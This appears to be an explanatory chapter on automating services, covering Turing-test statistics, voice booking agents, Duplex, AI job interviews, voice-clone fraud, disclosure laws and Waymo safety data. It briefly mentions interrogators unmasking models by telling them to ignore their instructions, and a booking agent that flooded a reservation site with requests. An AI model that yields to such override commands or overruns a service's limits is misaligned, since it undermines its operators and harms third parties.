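Suppose 100 callers each hear one voice, which is equally likely to be a human's or a machine's, and 50 of them guess correctly. The standard error measures the typical gap between a sample proportion and the true one, and for a proportion p in a sample of n it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. We would expect this result if callers couldn't tell the voices apart at all, but it would also be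 unsurprising if their true rate of correct guesses were 58 per cent.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. To support a claim of no important difference, researchers must choose a margin and then collect enough guesses for the whole confidence interval to fit inside it. If half the guesses are right, a margin of five percentage points either side of 50% requires about 385 callers, and a margin of one point requires about 9,600. A restaurant owner who wants to show that an assistant records bookings as well as her staff needs the same kind of test, but with more calls, because she has to measure both the assistant's error rate and the staff's.

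If researchers count "no significant difference from chance" as a pass, a small sample makes passing easier. Segersven and Henttonen used this criterion, which they had registered in advance. Of their 36 final verdicts, three were undecided and 17 of the other 33 were right, which gives a confidence interval for the judges' accuracy of about 34 to 69 per cent. The test shows that ChatGPT didn't fail badly in Finnish, but the result is also consistent with judges being right two times in three.

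Jones and Bergen recognised this problem and included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators usually identified the human when the alternative was ELIZA, so they weren't all guessing. The experiment could therefore detect a large difference, though it could have missed a modest one. When the alternative was LLaMa with its persona, students identified the human in 59 of 108 games, with an interval of about 45 to 64 per cent.

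### Other judges, other conditions

Rahimov and colleagues tested one small language model in two settings. When participants chatted with it alone for two minutes, 44 per cent recognised the persona version as a machine. When other participants had five minutes, a human to talk to in a second window and a bonus for the right answer, 71 per cent recognised it. Without a persona, the figures were 68 and 93 per cent. This suggests that conditions matter a great deal, but the researchers changed several of them at once. Also, every partner in the two-minute version was a machine, so a participant who called everybody a machine would have scored 100 per cent without being able to tell machines from humans.

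Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. In 37 games at a New Zealand university, only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human, and they suspect that five-minute limits explain why other researchers reported passes. Both persona models still passed in 15-minute games, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the prompts differed. LLaMa provides the closest to a fair test of the time limit's effect, because it played Prolific participants with the same persona at both lengths. Interrogators mistook it for the human in 65 per cent of the five-minute games and 56 per cent of the 15-minute games, a drop small enough to be chance.

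Sometimes a superficial clue may be enough to tell an AI from a human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* describes timed group chats in which people could identify the AI agents, whose messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'.

 Segersven and Henttonen removed that clue by instructing ChatGPT to match the length of the human's answer.

The observer can also be a program. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games to test how well language models can identify the machine. In the group chats in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), AI judges did worse than people. Passing as human in text does not carry over to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues found that listeners took nine voice systems for human only 7 to 31 per cent of the time.

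### Two phone lines with the same average

Comparing outcomes can also mislead us if we compare only averages. Suppose two restaurants each take 10,000 booking calls a year and get 9,800 right. At one, people answer the phone, and their 200 mistakes, such as a misspelled name or a table booked for half past seven instead of eight, are scattered through the year. At the other, an automated assistant answers. It makes only 80 such mistakes, but after a software update it cancels 120 bookings for the same Saturday and gives the tables away.

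Both restaurants have a success rate of 98 per cent. The one with human staff gives out some free desserts over the year to make up for mistakes, while the one with the assistant has 120 angry parties at the door on one night. Someone who compared them only during ordinary weeks would prefer the assistant, because its error rate would be 0.8 per cent against the staff's 2 per cent.

Averages can also hide how serious a mistake is. If the assistant wrongly tells one guest in 10,000 that a dish is safe for her nut allergy, its success rate falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Even if 1,000 test calls contained no such mistake, the assistant could still make 30 a year, by the rule of thumb used for the refund model.

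People also make serious mistakes, and a fair comparison has to include them. But different employees rarely make the same mistake on the same night, and managers know from long experience how tired or careless people go wrong. AI Snake Oil describes AI as superhuman in many ways while lacking a toddler's understanding in others, so it may fail at tasks where nobody would think to test a human. The owner would be wise to set separate margins for ordinary mistakes and disasters. The same applies to taxis, because fatal crashes are too rare to show up in passengers' ratings.

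The premise that services improve in small steps usually concerns their average performance. A rising average is good evidence about everyday harm but weak evidence about catastrophe, which is rare by definition.

### Why services are easier to match than people

Interrogators in a Turing test are trying to identify the machine. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about subjects such as opinions, emotions and experiences in half. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. A diner calling to move her reservation to eight o'clock does none of this. She is off the phone within a minute, and she has no human on another line to compare with.

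The narrow subject also helps the service pass as human, because callers to a booking line don't ask about personal experiences. Segersven and Henttonen recall an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Many businesses have also made their human service more uniform by giving staff a script for greeting callers and taking their details. The more closely an employee follows a script, the less there is for a machine to imitate. Engineers may also be able to learn what good performance looks like from thousands of recorded calls and the outcome of each booking, whereas nobody has that many recordings of how a particular friend responds to bad news.

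Jones and Bergen conclude that current models could replace, without anyone noticing, the parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. This claim covers only part of each job. The waiter who answers the phone may also remember that a regular customer's husband has died, and quietly give her a different table from the one they used to share. A taxi driver may notice that his passenger is having a stroke. Companies seldom record such things, so a machine could match a human on every measured result while customers lost something they valued.

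A job can also be broader than it sounds. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in AI Snake Oil that no company had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, although the task seems trivial for people. The agent that got its owner blocked by Resy could ask for a table, but a human assistant would also have known, without being told, not to flood the site with requests.

### When both parties are machines

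Machines need to imitate people only when they deal with people. If a diner's software agent phones a restaurant's automated assistant to book a table, one program turns the request into speech and the other turns the speech back into text. If the programs could exchange data in an agreed format, the agent could send the date, time, name and number of guests directly, and neither program would need to sound human. Similarly, driverless cars have to guess what human drivers will do, but they could send one another their intended speeds and turns.

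Human-like service may therefore be a temporary stage, although it could last a long time. A restaurant with a paper diary has no data link, and pedestrians will not start broadcasting their intentions. While some people and businesses cannot exchange data with machines, a machine that can talk to anybody has an advantage over one that can talk only to other machines. Fraudsters will also have a lasting reason to imitate people.

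It is unclear whether data links would make automated services safer. Programmers can specify a message's format in written rules and test it as they would test the if-then refund rule, and accents can't cause errors. But a manager can listen to a phone call between two machines and object to what she hears. She could not have followed the steakhouse agent's rapid checks for new tables, which didn't require the agent to sound human.

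## Automated phone assistants

For much of the last fifty years, businesses have tried to get machines to take phone calls like that of a diner who wants to move Friday's table for four from seven o'clock to eight. They have built three main kinds of system, and each handles that call differently.

### One call, three generations

The oldest automated phone assistant is the touch-tone menu, in which the diner presses keys to choose among branches that programmers wrote in advance. Each key sends its own pair of tones, so the program doesn't process speech and can't misrecognize her words. The number of branches is limited, so a patient tester could try every one.

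Speech systems of the early Siri generation let her talk. One trained model turns her speech into text, and another matches the text to an "intent" from a fixed list, such as "new booking", "change booking" or "opening hours". The system also fills in a form with details such as Friday, four people and eight o'clock. Ordinary software then runs the procedure that programmers wrote for that intent. "Can we make it eight?" and "Could you push us back an hour?" can both lead to the right procedure, which is an improvement over the menu. But if she adds that half past seven would do as long as they aren't sitting at the bar, the form has no field for seating, and the system ignores the condition or asks her to repeat herself.

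In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose work in the 1980s helped lay the groundwork for these assistants, said he was both proud of them and embarrassed by them. He explained that people mostly say the same sentences, so a system that captures the regularities can seem intelligent without understanding anything. That may be enough for a restaurant's booking line.

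The third kind uses a language model. Companies call it a voice agent, although it is usually an assistant. The model receives the whole sentence about the bar, checks the reservation book and replies that there is a window table at half past seven.

### Inside a voice agent

Most voice agents are "cascades" of separate programs that run in sequence. A speech recogniser converts the sound into text by estimating which units of speech it contains and then which words are most likely. A language model generates a reply from the text, the conversation so far and the restaurant's standing instructions, using tools such as the reservation book if necessary. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound.

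Speech synthesis is harder than it seems because the same text can be spoken in different ways. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2025) notes that a speaker might stress any one of the three words in "I like apples", but no person would say the average of those three versions. Modern systems therefore pick one plausible version at random. This makes them sound more natural, but King says they are also less predictable and less stable than older systems.

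The agent also has to work out when the caller has finished speaking. A common method is to wait for a short silence. If the wait is too short, the agent interrupts a caller who has paused to look at her diary, and if it is too long, the line seems dead. In conversation between people, the most common gap between turns is under a fifth of a second, so listeners must plan their replies while the other person is still talking. People also say "uh-huh" or "ok" over each other to show that they are listening, and the agent has to keep talking when a caller does this.

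The delays in a cascade add up. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a technical tutorial from 2026, reports that its own pipeline takes about three quarters of a second to produce any sound. Callers can wait much longer. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) measured the delay from the listener's side in agents that negotiate freight rates. The median wait for a real answer was 2.6 seconds with one cascade and 3.1 seconds with another. Calling a tool added about a second.

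The alternative to a cascade is a speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. It can make use of a hesitant tone that a transcript would lose, and some of these models can listen while they speak. However, engineers can't inspect or adjust the stages separately. Popoca Moran and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's GPT-Live, against the two cascades, with 77 calls to each. It was hardly faster, at 2.4 seconds, but it was better at recognising numbers. The cascades got about 5 or 6 per cent of words wrong overall but 13 per cent of amounts of money, which are the words that matter most in a negotiation. GPT-Live got under 3 per cent of amounts wrong.

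The cascades also sometimes wrongly registered an agreement when the recorded carrier said "ok" while the agent was still talking. This happened in three of 15 calls with one cascade and two of 15 with the other, but in none of the 15 calls with GPT-Live. The engineers had put the shipper's maximum price in separate, ordinary software, which rejected any higher offer. This is the same kind of barrier as the refund rule that blocks late deposits, and it works well against overpaying, but it can't stop an agent from agreeing to a permitted price that the other side never accepted. These counts are small, all the recordings came from one speaker, and the researchers work for a freight company that is building such an agent, so other products could do better or worse.

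The gap is bigger on harder jobs. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as returning goods, changing flights and sorting out phone bills. Simulated callers made the requests, and the researchers checked whether the right changes ended up in the company's database. The models completed 31 to 51 per cent of tasks on clear lines with American accents, and 26 to 38 per cent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, a text model, completed 85 per cent when it had time to reason.

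A single misheard name can make a call fail, because the caller then fails the security check. Accents alone lowered the score of xAI's model by 38 per cent but barely affected Google's, so an average could hide very poor service for some callers. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, and moving a table booking is much easier than most of these tasks.

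Much of the progress from phone menus to voice agents was gradual. Recognisers made fewer errors, and synthetic voices became steadily more natural over decades. Two changes are harder to describe as gradual. First, programmers no longer list everything the system can say or everything a caller can ask for, so testers cannot try every branch. Second, King regards the latest gain in naturalness as one more step in a long journey, but he calls its effect on listeners "not incremental, but a step change", because they may now believe they are hearing a person.

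### The people behind Google Duplex

The public got its first good look at a convincing phone assistant in May 2018, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented Duplex. It called a hair salon to make an appointment and a restaurant to ask for information, saying "umm" and "mm-hmm" in the right places. Gizmodo Australia recalled a year later that Pichai had presented it as entirely automated. Many people objected that Duplex had tricked the staff who answered, and Google then confirmed that it would identify itself on calls, according to TechSpot's *A quarter of Google Duplex calls are made by humans*.

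In May 2019 the New York Times reported that many Duplex calls weren't automated. Google told the newspaper that about 25 per cent of calls started with a person in a call centre, and that people intervened in 15 per cent. Futurism took the second figure as a share of all calls, which would mean that people took part in 40 per cent. SlashGear's *Google Duplex Often Uses Humans To Make Its Calls* took it as a share of the calls that the machine started, which would bring the total to about 36 per cent. In the Times's tests, people completed three of the four successful bookings, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). In one call, Duplex apparently missed the cues that tables were available.

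Digital Trends reported that Nick Fox, a Google vice president, said the company was in no rush to remove people from the process because it didn't want to make life harder for restaurants. That was reasonable, but it made progress difficult to judge from outside. A diner who got her table couldn't know whether software or a call centre had booked it. If Google had slowly reduced the human share from 40 per cent to zero, her experience might not have changed.

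By 2026, businesses were using machines both to make and to answer phone calls. Since 2025, Google's search engine has offered Americans an AI that phones local businesses to ask about prices and availability. Other products, such as Revmo AI's and Greene King's Charlie, answer calls. Trained staff still make some of the calls in Meta's test of Muse. Independent figures on how often any of these services succeed without human help are scarce, and a comparison with Duplex would need them.

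### An AI interviewer on trial

The best field evidence on voice agents comes from job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company in the Philippines that hires customer-service staff for large American and European firms. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications, about 60 per cent to an AI interviewer called Anna and 20 per cent to a human recruiter. Applicants in the remaining 20 per cent could choose between the two. Anna used the same question guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a written test, and decided whom to hire.

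Applicants who had a human interviewer got job offers in 8.70 per cent of cases, and those who had Anna got them in 9.73 per cent. That is about one extra offer per hundred applicants, or a rise of 12 per cent. They were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters hadn't seen this coming. About 60 per cent had expected the AI's interviews to be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

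Recruiters knew which interviews Anna had conducted, and in the human condition they assessed interviews they had conducted themselves. They may have been more lenient with applicants they hadn't met, which would lead to more offers even if Anna's interviews were no better. Retention is some evidence against this. Lower standards should lead to more people leaving, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those Anna had interviewed were 6 per cent more likely to still be in the job a month later.

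Transcripts suggest that consistency was part of the advantage, since Anna covered more of the required topics on average. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel), the 2026 version of the paper, argues that differences in how recruiters conduct interviews add noise to hiring decisions, and that an AI interviewer reduces this noise while still adapting its questions to each applicant. It also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

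Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly overall. They found Anna less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination in Anna's interviews (3.3 per cent against 6.0). When they had a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. That figure should be treated with some caution, because Anna phoned applicants who didn't choose in time to explain the process and ask which they preferred. However, 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent of Anna's interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

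Anna therefore matched human interviewers on the outcomes the company cared about without passing as human. This is better evidence than any Turing test for the continuity argument's picture of useful, incremental automation. However, the interviews were short, structured and for entry-level jobs, and a person still made the hiring decision.

### Firms that changed their minds

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of replacing support staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as before and the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg the company had focused too much on cost and quality had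 suffered. It began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant.

Klarna's assistant worked mainly by text, but Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, had the same trouble with a phone assistant. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying its new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

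Both reversals fit the continuity argument quite well, because the companies noticed a problem and corrected it within about a year. But they had help from customers who complained and, at the bank, from a union that knew how long the queues were. Klarna's first figures may also have overstated how well the assistant worked, since a two-minute chat may have ended because the customer gave up.

### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

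A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of each person reading aloud. Fifty British listeners heard the real voices and the clones, each saying one sentence, and judged whether each was human. They judged 62 per cent of the real voices and 58 per cent of the clones to be human.

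Psychologists measure this kind of ability with d′ ("d-prime"), which separates skill from a general habit of answering "human". The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of human and AI voices, respectively, that a listener calls human, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For H = 0.62 and F = 0.58, d′ is about 0.31 − 0.20, or 0.1. A d′ of zero means the listener can't tell the two apart. Synthetic voices that didn't copy anyone were easier to detect, and a separate group of listeners called them human 41 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for the real voices.

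The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the recordings, so listeners lost some of the clues of everyday speech. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) suggests that these clues matter. Its listeners heard a real recording and a clone and had to say which was real. When the speech came from recorded meetings, they chose the best system's clone in 35.6 per cent of rounds, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The clones copied the voice but lacked the sounds around it and the changing pace of natural speech.

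Conversation is harder still for machines. In a study by Li and colleagues, listeners mostly recognised voice systems as machines. The systems kept track of a short conversation almost as well as people did, but their rhythm and intonation were too regular. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who knew it least. People may therefore get better at spotting machines as they meet more of them, at least until the voices improve again.

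A fraudster's task is easier because he only has to sound enough like one particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said "same person" 83 per cent of the time. The figure was 11 per cent when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

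Voice clones may be more persuasive than the people they copy. In *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 86 non-native English speakers and had 177 Americans rate the results. The raters found the clones warmer, more authoritative and more human-like than the originals, and said they would trust the clones more. Cloning also shifted the accents towards native English, which may explain part of the effect. A speaker's family might notice the change in accent, but a bank clerk who had never spoken to that person would have no reason to.

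### Impersonation fraud

Fraud is the clearest case of harm that arises just because people can't tell a synthetic voice from a real one. A thief can find a video of a young man online, clone his voice, and phone the man's grandmother, pretending to be him and saying he has crashed the car and needs money for bail. The thief doesn't need to break into a bank's computers, because the grandmother can send the money from her own account. Lavan said that making the clones for her experiment took "minimal expertise, only a few minutes of voice recordings, and almost no money", according to Queen Mary University of London.

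The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024. This figure covers people who posed as relatives, companies or officials by any method, and nobody knows how much of it involved cloned voices. Victims who sent money to a voice on a bad line often can't tell whether they heard a clone or a good mimic, so complaints will become a less reliable measure of how common clones are as clones become more convincing. This weakens the view that everyday harms show up in statistics and get corrected.

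Automatic detection is of limited help. King points out that detectors do poorly on clones made by a method that is new to them, and that every detector labels some genuine speech as fake. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls a day and ten of them use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 90 per cent of clones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real callers will flag nine cloned calls and about 1,000 genuine ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, so the bank would need another way to check who was calling. It could ring the customer back on a number it already has, which works however good the clone is, and families can do the same.

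### The duty to disclose

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn this by the start of the interaction. The rule exempts cases where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A robotic voice might make it obvious, but the exemption covers fewer systems as voices become more human-like. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

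In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 federal law on automated calls, which means that callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. The ruling concerns calls that a business makes, so it doesn't require a restaurant's assistant to tell diners who phone in that it is a machine.

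State laws fill part of the gap. California's 2019 law forbids using undisclosed bots to deceive people online in order to sell something or influence a vote, so it mostly doesn't cover ordinary phone calls. Utah generally requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks, and it requires some licensed professions to disclose this without being asked in high-risk conversations. Maine prohibits businesses from using a chatbot that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice.

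Some businesses object that disclosure makes a good service worse, because people dismiss a machine before finding out whether it can help. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) supports this objection. It reports an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company received sales calls from people or from a voice bot. When the bot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80 per cent. Customers who were told cut the conversation short and thought the same bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

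Disclosure can reduce sales without making the service worse, since a customer is entitled to hang up when she learns that the caller is a bot. The interview experiment also suggests that disclosure doesn't have to ruin a service people want. Anna identified itself as an AI on every call, and only 5 per cent of applicants left because of it. However, Jabarian and Henkel had no group that spoke to an undisclosed AI, so they couldn't measure the effect of disclosure. Their applicants also wanted a job, whereas people who receive a sales call lose nothing by hanging up.

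Requiring disclosure does little against fraud, because thieves won't comply. It could even help them a little, because if every lawful machine announces itself, people may come to assume that a voice that doesn't is human. The grandmother would then have one more reason to believe that her grandson was on the line.

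## Driverless ride-hailing

A driverless taxi hardly needs a disclosure law, because passengers can see that nobody is in the driver's seat. But they can't tell how the car navigates traffic or whether a person in another city has just helped it.

### One ride home

When someone in San Francisco orders a Waymo, the app first checks that the pickup and destination are inside the service area. Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped, a restriction that analysts cited by Quartz (2026) count among the limits of its safety data. The rules also vary by place and passenger. According to Waymo's blog, teenagers in Nashville can ride alone within a 50-square-mile area. When the company opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

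During the ride, the car's computer repeats four steps many times a second, starting with sensing. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* describes radar units around the body of Waymo's fifth-generation car and cameras on top, which together give it a view in every direction. The car also has lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Trained models turn all these measurements into a list of objects, such as a parked van and a cyclist travelling at 12 mph just behind it.

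In the second step, the software predicts what each object might do over the next few seconds. It might give a probability of 0.9 that the cyclist will swing out around the van and 0.1 that she will stop behind it.

In the third step, planning, the software compares possible paths and speeds for the car and scores them for safety, legality, comfort and progress. Staying at 25 mph would be fine if the cyclist stopped but would bring the car too close if she swung out, so slowing down scores better. The last step, control, converts the chosen plan into amounts of steering and braking. The cycle starts again with new measurements a fraction of a second later, so the software can quickly drop a wrong prediction about the cyclist.

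### When the car is unsure

More measurements can't solve some problems. If a lorry is blocking the lane with its hazard lights on, the software may not be able to tell whether the lorry will move in ten seconds or stay all night. The car can wait, find a way around, or request remote assistance, which is help from a distant human when an automated service can't handle a case.

Much of what the public knows about this help emerged in February 2026. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies asking who their remote staff were and what they could do. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's staff work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, according to SFist (2026). The companies replied by letter over the following weeks, beginning with Waymo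 and Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks.

Waymo said in its letter that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. They don't watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a request, the system passes it to a free agent with the right training, who usually deals with it within seconds. The agent may only have to check whether the interior is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. A senior team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

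The car's software controls steering and braking throughout, and it can reject an agent's suggestion or delay acting on it. In one example from Waymo, a car received a suggested route, detected a cyclist about to cross it, and waited until she had passed. The company also said that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an agent answers.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance while watching video, so any delay in the connection is dangerous. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the company's American centres, and about 250 to those abroad. At 30 mph a car travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver would be reacting to an out-of-date view of the street. The delay matters much less when an agent is only answering a question about a parked lorry.

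Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. It said in its letter that staff can take direct control of a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to get it out of a dangerous position. Waymo has a narrower tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

Advice can still have a large effect on what a car does. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These are preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting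 pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The doubt seems justified. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way. But the car in Austin asked about the bus because its software couldn't settle the question, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

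Markey's staff also worry about agents abroad, who hold Philippine driving licences and have slower connections. The agent who made this mistake was in Michigan, so neither factor explains it.

### The fleets and their crash record

Waymo is by far the largest driverless ride-hailing company in the United States. It had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, and in September it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to Hubbard. By the end of June its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its American rivals have published much less data. Tesla has run a driverless service in Austin since June 2025, and Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas. Baidu's Apollo Go in China is probably the closest competitor in size. It reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week.

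The best peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers also concerns Waymo. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, and it covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85 per cent. Waymo conducted the study itself and chose the methods.

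The researchers calculated the human crash rate by dividing the number of police-reported crashes in the places where Waymo operates by the miles people drove there. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The human and Waymo figures both include every crash of the relevant kind, whoever was at fault.

Waymo now applies the same method to all 271.3 million miles, driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table uses the company's crash counts. The 95 per cent intervals are approximate and treat the human rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

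| Type of crash | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

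The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A cautious car has less control over whether other vehicles hit it than over whether it hits them.

One objection to these figures is that people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 to about 74 per cent, which is still large.

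Injuries may also have fallen because nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger, as Hubbard reports, leaving nobody inside to hurt. But crashes in which an airbag went off fell by 82 per cent too, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk people and people in old cars, so we can't use it to compare Waymo with a sober professional in a new car. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. We can't tell from the data how the cars would do in heavy snow, because the five areas get very little of it.

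Still, these objections fall far short of explaining the difference. On ordinary injury crashes, Waymo's outcomes are much better than those of the average human driver on the same streets.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo groups them with serious injuries because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

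The standard estimate of how many miles would be enough comes from Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet with death rate r drives m miles, we should expect rm deaths, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−rm). This probability falls to 5 per cent when rm is about 3, which is where the rule of thumb for testing the refund model comes from. So the distance needed is

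m = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that drove about 275 million miles without a death would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In February 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace its fleet would need about sixteen months.

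Waymo was 3.7 million miles short of the figure at the end of June, so it very probably passed it in early July. However, the calculation only holds if nobody has died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Waymo's earlier record includes three crashes with a serious injury or death, but its published totals don't separate serious injuries from deaths.

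Nothing in the police account suggests that the Waymo caused the Dallas death. But the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a consistent comparison has to include this one. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with three, to about 710 million. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would have been about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so one or two more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

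The national rate of 1.09 is also an imperfect benchmark. Suppose two people each drive 100 million miles and then collide, killing a passenger. Together they have caused one death in 200 million miles, but each has been involved in one death in 100 million. The national rate is calculated the first way, while a fleet that counts every fatal crash involving its cars uses the second, which makes the fleet look worse. On the other hand, the national rate includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal than on the city streets in Waymo's record, so the 275 million miles are a rough milestone.

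Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own software, and the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

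The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because each version has too few on its own, but an update can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed.

### School buses, dark traffic lights and a child

Waymo's trouble with school buses began before the wrong answer in Austin. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after footage showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta as children got off. The company issued a recall, which was a software update, and said every car had the update by 17 November.

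Nearly a year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the reported incidents happened after the update. Waymo had reported no collisions in its recall filing.

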